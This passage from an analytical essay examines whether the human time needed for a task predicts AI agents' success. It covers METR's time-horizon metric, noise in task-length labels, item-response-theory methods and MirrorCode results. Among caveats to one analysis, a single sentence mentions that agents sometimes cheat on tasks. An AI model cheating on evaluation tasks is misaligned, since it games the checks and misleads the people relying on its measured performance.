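Such errors don't cancel out, even though some labels are too long and others too short. Suppose an agent's true 50% horizon is 4 hours and b is 1, so its true 80% horizon is 1 hour. Suppose also that a third of the labels are correct, a third are three times too long and a third are three times too short, and that the suite has equally many tasks at every length on a logarithmic scale.

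Tasks labeled 1 hour then really take 20 minutes, 1 hour or 3 hours. The agent succeeds on 92%, 80% and 57% of these, an average of 76%. The easier tasks raise the average by less than the harder ones lower it, because success on a 1-hour task is already high and can't rise above 100%. Among tasks labeled 16 hours, success is already low, so the shorter tasks raise the average by more than the longer ones lower it. The measured curve is therefore too low for short tasks and too high for long ones, which makes it flatter than the true curve.

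A flatter curve drops to 80% at a shorter label, 48 minutes in this example, so the agent's 80% horizon looks a fifth shorter than it is. The 50% point doesn't move, because the errors cancel out there.

Overestimates and underestimates stop balancing among the longest tasks in the suite. Suppose that no task really takes more than 8 hours. Any task labeled 16 hours must then be a task of about 5 hours that somebody overestimated, because no task is long enough to have been underestimated at 16 hours. The agent succeeds on 43% of the tasks with this label.

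| Label | Success with exact labels | With errors, tasks of every length | With errors, no task over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 36% | 47% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 24% | 43% |
| Apparent 80% horizon | 60 minutes | 48 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Apparent 50% horizon | 4 hours | 4 hours | 6.9 hours |

The same errors make the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long. The 50% horizon is only too long for models strong enough that it falls near the length of the suite's longest tasks. The example exaggerates this effect because in real suites the number of tasks falls gradually as tasks get longer.

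METR tried to correct for noise in the task lengths with a method called SIMEX, which adds random errors of increasing size to the lengths, refits the curve each time, and extrapolates the trend back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. For models before Opus 4.5, it made little difference to the 50% horizon but consistently raised the 80% horizon.

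METR estimates that noise might account for about 30% of frontier models' 50% horizons, though it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The range is wide because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Undoing a 150% increase means dividing by 2.5, a 60% reduction. In a simpler check, METR capped every label at 8 hours, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

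Noise also affects Hamilton's result, because it flattens the curve and a flatter curve has a lower Weibull shape. METR also fitted the Weibull curve to Opus 4.6, and the ratio between the model's 80% and 50% horizons implies a shape of about 0.5 before the correction and about 0.66 after it. On these figures, errors in the human times explain only part of the apparent fall in the hazard.

### Whether the trend survives

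METR replies that the exact horizon of any model matters less than the rate of growth. In its January note, METR reports that adding random noise to the human times barely changed the results. It also argues that even errors that grew with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

This is correct for an error that affects all lengths equally. If every label is twice as long as it should be, so is every horizon, and the doubling time is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving all horizons would delay the date at which a model reaches a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

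Errors that grow with task length would affect the trend more. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and that of OpenAI's o3 was 110 minutes, which is 11.7 doublings. If the labels are right for GPT-2's tasks but three times too long for o3's, the real growth was 10.1 doublings. The doubling time would then rise from 207 days to about 240, at the edge of the interval Kwa and colleagues give. So the long-run trend can withstand quite a large error of this kind.

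Errors in human task times can distort the measured growth rate when the tasks span a shorter range, as Kwa and colleagues found when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had guessed how long each task would take an engineer already familiar with the code. Four tasks in the category "under 15 minutes" took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, about eight times as long on average as the value the analysis used. Two tasks in a longer category took about as long as expected. Underestimating only the easy tasks makes weak models look weaker and growth look faster. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. The check covered only six tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

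The growth in time horizons since 2025 also covers only a few doublings, and it depends on tasks that mostly have no human timings. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 3.6 doublings. METR's noise correction for Opus 4.6 lowers this to 3.0, which makes the doubling time over that period 22% longer. A 60% reduction in Opus 4.6's estimate, which METR can't rule out, would instead lower it to 2.3 and make the doubling time 58% longer.

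## Where human time mispredicts difficulty for AI agents

A task can take a person a long time because it involves reading a manual or typing out code, which models do quickly. METR explains that agents finish tasks sooner than people partly because they take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and need to look up fewer things. Other tasks are quick for people but hard for models. A person can find a button on a crowded screen at a glance, while a model may misjudge where it is. A person also remembers how to use a program they learned the day before, but a model starts each session with no memory of the last one unless the harness saved notes.

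These differences matter because their effect varies with the mix of activities in each task. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, like the reading and debugging tasks in the earlier example. If the effect were the same for every task, human time would be off by a constant factor, which would do no harm.

### Computer use and software

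The largest known mispredictions come from comparing different kinds of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld's desktop tasks and WebArena's website tasks.

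The table converts this gap into error rates, taking 100 minutes as the software horizon and assuming a constant hazard.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon | Error rate per human minute | Error rate per human second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and reasoning | 100 minutes | 0.7% | 0.012% |
| Computer use, if 40 times shorter | 2.5 minutes | 24% | 0.46% |
| Computer use, if 100 times shorter | 1 minute | 50% | 1.15% |

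In either unit, a rate fitted on software tasks greatly overestimates how often agents succeed at computer use. It predicts that an agent will complete a two-minute desktop task 99% of the time, when the true figure would be between 25% and 57%.

Agents' poor visual perception is part of the explanation. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, though clicking accurately takes a person almost no time. But WebArena agents received the structure of each page as text, and their horizons were short too, so inaccurate clicks can't be the full explanation. The figures describe models from early 2025. METR found that computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others and were about two years behind.

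The size of the gap is uncertain because most public leaderboards give only an overall score. Both a horizon and the slope of the curve can't be calculated from one score, so METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and an agent completes 10% of them. Under METR's assumption, the agent's horizon is about 9 seconds. If doubling the length divided the odds by 3.3 instead, the horizon would be 34 seconds. A wrong slope could therefore change the estimated horizon several-fold, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

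AI agents may be further behind on physical work. In its January note, METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Video length and job prices

A time horizon only makes sense if longer tasks are harder. METR tested this by measuring how much doubling a task's length changed each model's odds of success, and it excluded a benchmark from the main comparison if the odds changed by a factor of less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

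Questions about longer videos take people more time, but AI accuracy falls more slowly with video length than a constant error rate per minute would predict. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the error rate per minute were constant, a model that does this well on one-minute videos would do no better than chance on 45-minute videos. METR extrapolated the actual trend and found that success would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

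Long videos might contain much irrelevant footage, so METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect.

METR suspects that the number of basic steps doesn't grow with the length of the video. A question about who stole the necklace might depend on three scenes, whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours. Video length also differs from the time a person needs to answer, because a person can skip through a film. These results therefore count more against using video length as a substitute for human time than against human time itself.

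On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with the price range of the job. This result is harder to dismiss, because price should be a decent proxy for hours of engineering and the jobs look much like other software tasks on which human time predicts difficulty well. METR still had no explanation in its January note, six months later.

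Because of these exclusions, METR compared only domains where a horizon could be estimated. It found none in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but if human time predicts success poorly on much real work, that work won't appear on the chart.

### Weeks of programming in 14 hours

Human time can also make a task look much harder than it is for an agent. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR, models try to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. One of them, gotree, is a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI assistance. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251.

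An engineer would spend much of the time getting through the volume of work. At 40 hours a week, the estimate works out to between 24 and 200 lines of code an hour, and the engineer would also have to learn what 40 commands do.

The tasks also have an exact target. Epoch AI gives the agent the documentation, sample tests, and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. Whenever the agent is unsure how a command should behave, it can run the original. It can also check its code against the visible tests as often as it likes. Most mistakes are therefore detectable and easy to fix, so the multiplicative model's assumption that an error is fatal does not hold. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden to stop the agent from merely memorising the right outputs.

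Opus 4.7 has no published METR horizon, but Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope b of about 0.6 on METR's suite. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, an online critique from April 2026, says Epoch AI had already reported that Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit.

| Length of the task for a person | Success predicted by METR's curve | Success predicted by a constant hazard |
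|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (80 hours) | 24% | 1% |
| 17 weeks (680 hours) | 8% | Practically zero |

So the success is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard per human minute, but only mildly surprising under METR's flatter curve. Both predictions extrapolate well beyond the suite's longest tasks.

Three things weaken the example. Nobody timed an engineer rebuilding gotree, and the high end of the estimated time is 8.5 times the low end. The programs are open source, so models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had memorised, but it can't rule out that memory helped. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI calls near-perfect but the benchmark counts as a failure because it requires every test to pass.

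The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led the MirrorCode benchmark with a score of 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. A METR researcher who replied to the April critique said MirrorCode was less representative of the tasks already in METR's suite than hoped, and that models had partly saturated the benchmark during its development. METR has suggested that agents did so well because the tasks come with a precise specification that agents can check, and because AI companies may already train on similar tasks.

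Tasks can also be harder for agents than human time predicts. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The time a task takes a human doesn't indicate which way the work will be judged.

### Correlations inside METR's suite

Comparisons between domains are a severe test, since METR never claimed that a minute of making coffee equals a minute of debugging. Human time predicts success far better within METR's own suite, where it explains about 80% of the variation between tasks. But a commenter in an online discussion of the paper calculated that it explains less within each of the suite's three collections, with 27% for SWAA, 48% for HCAST and 1% for RE-Bench.

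The commenter concluded that much of the overall correlation comes from the types of task included at each length. In the commenter's example, adding many more fields of the same kind to a data file might double or quadruple the time a person needs to write a script to convert it, without making the task much harder for a model.

Another commenter objected that RE-Bench could hardly have produced any other result. METR assigns its tasks almost the same length, so there is no variation in human time for success to follow. To a lesser degree, the same goes for SWAA. This effect, which statisticians call range restriction, is easy to calculate. Suppose a task's difficulty is a multiple s of the logarithm of its human time, plus some scatter that has nothing to do with time. The share of variation that human time explains is then

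R² = s²V / (s²V + W)

where V is the variance of the logarithm of human time and W is the variance of the scatter. The same relationship with the same scatter gives a high R² if the tasks differ enormously in length and a low one if they don't.

An R² of 0.8 for the whole suite means s²V is four times W. In the next table, s and W stay fixed and only V shrinks. The tasks in the suite and in each collection are treated as evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

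| Collection | Human time | R² expected from the range alone | R² calculated by the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 26% | 27% |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 63% | 48% |
| RE-Bench | About 8 hours | 0% | 1% |

By this rough calculation, range restriction accounts for nearly all of the drop in SWAA and RE-Bench and about half of the drop in HCAST. The rest of HCAST's drop suggests that human time predicts difficulty somewhat less well within HCAST than the results for the whole suite imply.

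When the commenter left out the 21 HCAST tasks whose lengths researchers had only estimated, the R² fell further, to 41%. This is surprising because estimates are noisier than timings. Perhaps the estimated tasks include many of the longest ones, so dropping them narrows the range of lengths. Researchers may also have given long estimates to tasks that seemed hard, which would build the correlation into the data.

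The low figures within the collections therefore don't show that human time is useless for predicting difficulty. The scatter W is more informative than R² because it doesn't depend on which task lengths the suite includes.

Even W may hardly matter for ranking models. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that a horizon might add little information beyond a model's overall accuracy. METR's work on other domains partly supports this. The horizons METR estimated on its own suite from overall success rates alone were usually within 25% of those from the full method. Human times are used to convert scores into minutes, and errors in that conversion would leave the models in much the same order.

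### Recovering human time from model successes

If difficulty for models tracks human time closely, one should be able to work backwards and infer how long a task takes people from which models fail it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried this with item response theory. They pooled successes and failures from several benchmarks and fitted

success = logistic(a(θ − d))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The fit uses no human times. Only afterwards did they plot the difficulties of METR's tasks against the logarithm of human time. The points fell close to a straight line with an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

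The R² of 0.81 comes from tasks lasting from 1 second to 16 hours, and this wide range raises it here too. If those tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the predicted human time is still typically off by about a factor of 4.

A fourfold error can move a task into the next band on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators sorted 500 tasks into bands whose boundaries are also a factor of 4 apart.

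| Annotators' estimate | Number of tasks | Share that BRIDGE put in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% |
| All tasks | 500 | 41.6% |

Someone who put every task in the second band would be right 52% of the time. Liu and colleagues compare BRIDGE only with methods that did worse, such as asking Gemini 3 Pro to estimate the times, which was right 36.0% of the time. BRIDGE's weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.231, where 1 is perfect and always choosing the same band would score 0. So BRIDGE recovered some information about human time, but not much. It may be a little better than its scores in the table, because the annotators' bands are themselves guesses, and METR's contractors took far longer than the annotators expected on some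 of the easy tasks.

BRIDGE did better on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded times for the fastest human team. Its estimates were within a factor of 2 for 12 of 13 challenges, with an R² of 0.45. But Liu and colleagues had dropped every challenge that no model solved, because the difficulty of those challenges can't be estimated reliably. This excluded any challenge that people solve quickly but no model solves, which would be the strongest evidence against using human time to predict difficulty for models.

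Inferring human time from model performance has a more basic limit. If models fail a two-minute desktop task as often as they fail a two-hour programming task, BRIDGE would estimate that the desktop task takes a person two hours. On a benchmark where nobody has timed people, the method can't detect that human time mispredicts difficulty, because it assumes that tasks of equal difficulty for models take people equally long.

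### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured the scatter directly with a similar model. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its human time, and each task also has a residual that makes it easier or harder than others of the same length. One standard deviation of this residual was equivalent to multiplying the human time by 4.7, close to the factor of 4 implied by BRIDGE. A 10-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult for models as a typical 47-minute task, and one that is two standard deviations harder matches a typical task of nearly four hours.

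Some of this scatter comes from errors in the human times, which Moss treated as exact. Subtracting the variance of those errors, using METR's estimates, reduces the factor of 4.7 to between 3 and 3.6. Roughly half to two thirds of the variance would then come from real differences in difficulty between tasks that take people equally long.

Moss argued that this makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. An 80% horizon can mean the length at which an agent completes a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it completes 80% of all attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter because, at that success rate, harder tasks lower the average by more than easier ones raise it. Timing errors shorten an 80% horizon for the same reason. The 50% horizon is the same under both definitions.

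| Model | Moss: typical task | METR's 80% horizon | Moss: random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 minutes | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |

(The second row follows a METR researcher's reading of Moss's charts, and the researcher wasn't certain which model it was.)

Moss had described METR's figure as the horizon for a typical task. The METR researcher replied that it is closer to the horizon for a random one. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the curve already reflects differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which make it flatter. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong but doubted that METR's figure corresponds exactly to either definition.

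A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and agreed that the horizon for a random task is the right one to report. But the statistician's model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. The statistician guessed that Moss's model counts errors in researchers' estimates as differences in difficulty, because it treats estimated and timed tasks the same way.

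A quick calculation also suggests that the scatter alone can't produce such a large gap. With a factor of 4.7 per standard deviation, a fifth of tasks are more than 3.7 times as hard as a typical task of their length. To succeed on 80% of random tasks, an agent that always succeeds below some level of difficulty and always fails above it would need tasks 3.7 times shorter than the typical task at its limit. For an agent whose curve has a slope b of 1, the reduction is only a factor of about 1.7. Moss's two figures for each model differ by a factor of more than 20, so most of the gap must come from another part of the statistical model. One candidate is discrimination, which is how well a task separates strong models from weak ones. If some tasks do this poorly, even a strong model will fail them fairly often, which lowers the average success rate at every length.

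The tenfold correction therefore looks much too large, but the estimate of the scatter is better supported because it fits GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks near its horizon.

The random-task definition lowers all models' horizons together, which limits its effect on forecasts. Moss found that it delays the forecast date of a one-month 80% horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the growth curve.

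### Looking for the missing property

If tasks of equal length differ several-fold in difficulty, some other property of the tasks should explain the difference. In an analysis posted online in June 2026, the author looked for such a property in HCAST and RE-Bench. They placed GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment and had it answer about 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can check its score with little effort, whether known approaches are enough, and whether the task resembles ordinary training data. They then calculated the gap between each model's success rate and the rate METR's curve predicts from human time, averaged it over four recent models, and compared tasks with and without each property.

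One question was whether a task is many short tasks joined together, with no part taking more than 5% of the total time. This is relevant to the multiplicative model because the arrangement of subtasks shouldn't matter if human minutes simply count them. But if agents lose track of long dependencies, chains of small separate jobs should be easier than their length suggests.

The three properties that the author had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction to the one expected. Among the wider set that the author had planned to test, only needing nothing beyond known approaches had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures.

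The author leaves open the possibility that such properties matter. The suite contains only software tasks that a program can grade, so it may lack the contrasts that matter most. A yes-or-no answer is a crude description of a task, and GPT-5.4 may have answered some questions badly, since the author checked only a few answers by hand and didn't show it model solutions. An agent that cheats gets a zero even on a task it could have done honestly. Some websites used in the tasks have changed since people were timed. The expected success rates also depend on METR's curve having the right shape and on the human times being accurate.

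Timing error is probably a serious handicap. If it accounts for a third or more of the scatter, no property of the task can explain that part, and real effects are harder to detect. The author still believes that agents do best on work that is close to their training data and lets them improve a solution bit by bit. That view fits MirrorCode well but gets little support from this analysis.

### Whether time measures difficulty for people

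A more radical objection is that duration doesn't measure difficulty even for humans. Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. It would be odd to say that Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard as Shannon's. Digging a canal by hand, factoring a huge number and persuading a president to end a war are difficult in different ways, and Scholl doubts that hours can measure them all on one scale. It also doesn't seem illuminating to describe what set Isaac Newton apart as a longer time horizon.

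Scholl also argues that benchmarks favour tasks whose solutions a program can check, which are the easiest for companies to train models on. METR concedes much of this in its January note, where it says that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, and that it mostly builds tasks which models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two.

One commenter replied that a measure of AI ability needn't explain differences between people. Working memory limits human thinking, but measuring it might reveal nothing about the abilities of aliens who had far more of it than they needed. This is a fair point, but it is also a reason to doubt that human time captures what limits a model.

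METR can use human time as long as it predicts success, even if it isn't the same thing as difficulty. A language model's size similarly predicts its performance, though no one has derived that relationship from first principles. Scholl allows that odd proxies sometimes work and mentions Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Whether human time works has to be tested, and the answer differs for each set of tasks. For most of METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty to within a factor of about 3 to 5. A curve from software tasks was wrong by a factor of 40 to 100 when applied to desktop work, and the gap between Shannon and Amundsen is larger than that.

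A commenter proposed dropping time and rating tasks the way chess players are rated, with each failure by a solver counting as a win for the task. This amounts to item response theory, and it avoids Scholl's objection because the difficulty comes from the solvers' results. However, if every solver fails a task, the ratings can't show whether it is slightly or far out of reach, so even a rough human time is still useful for such tasks.
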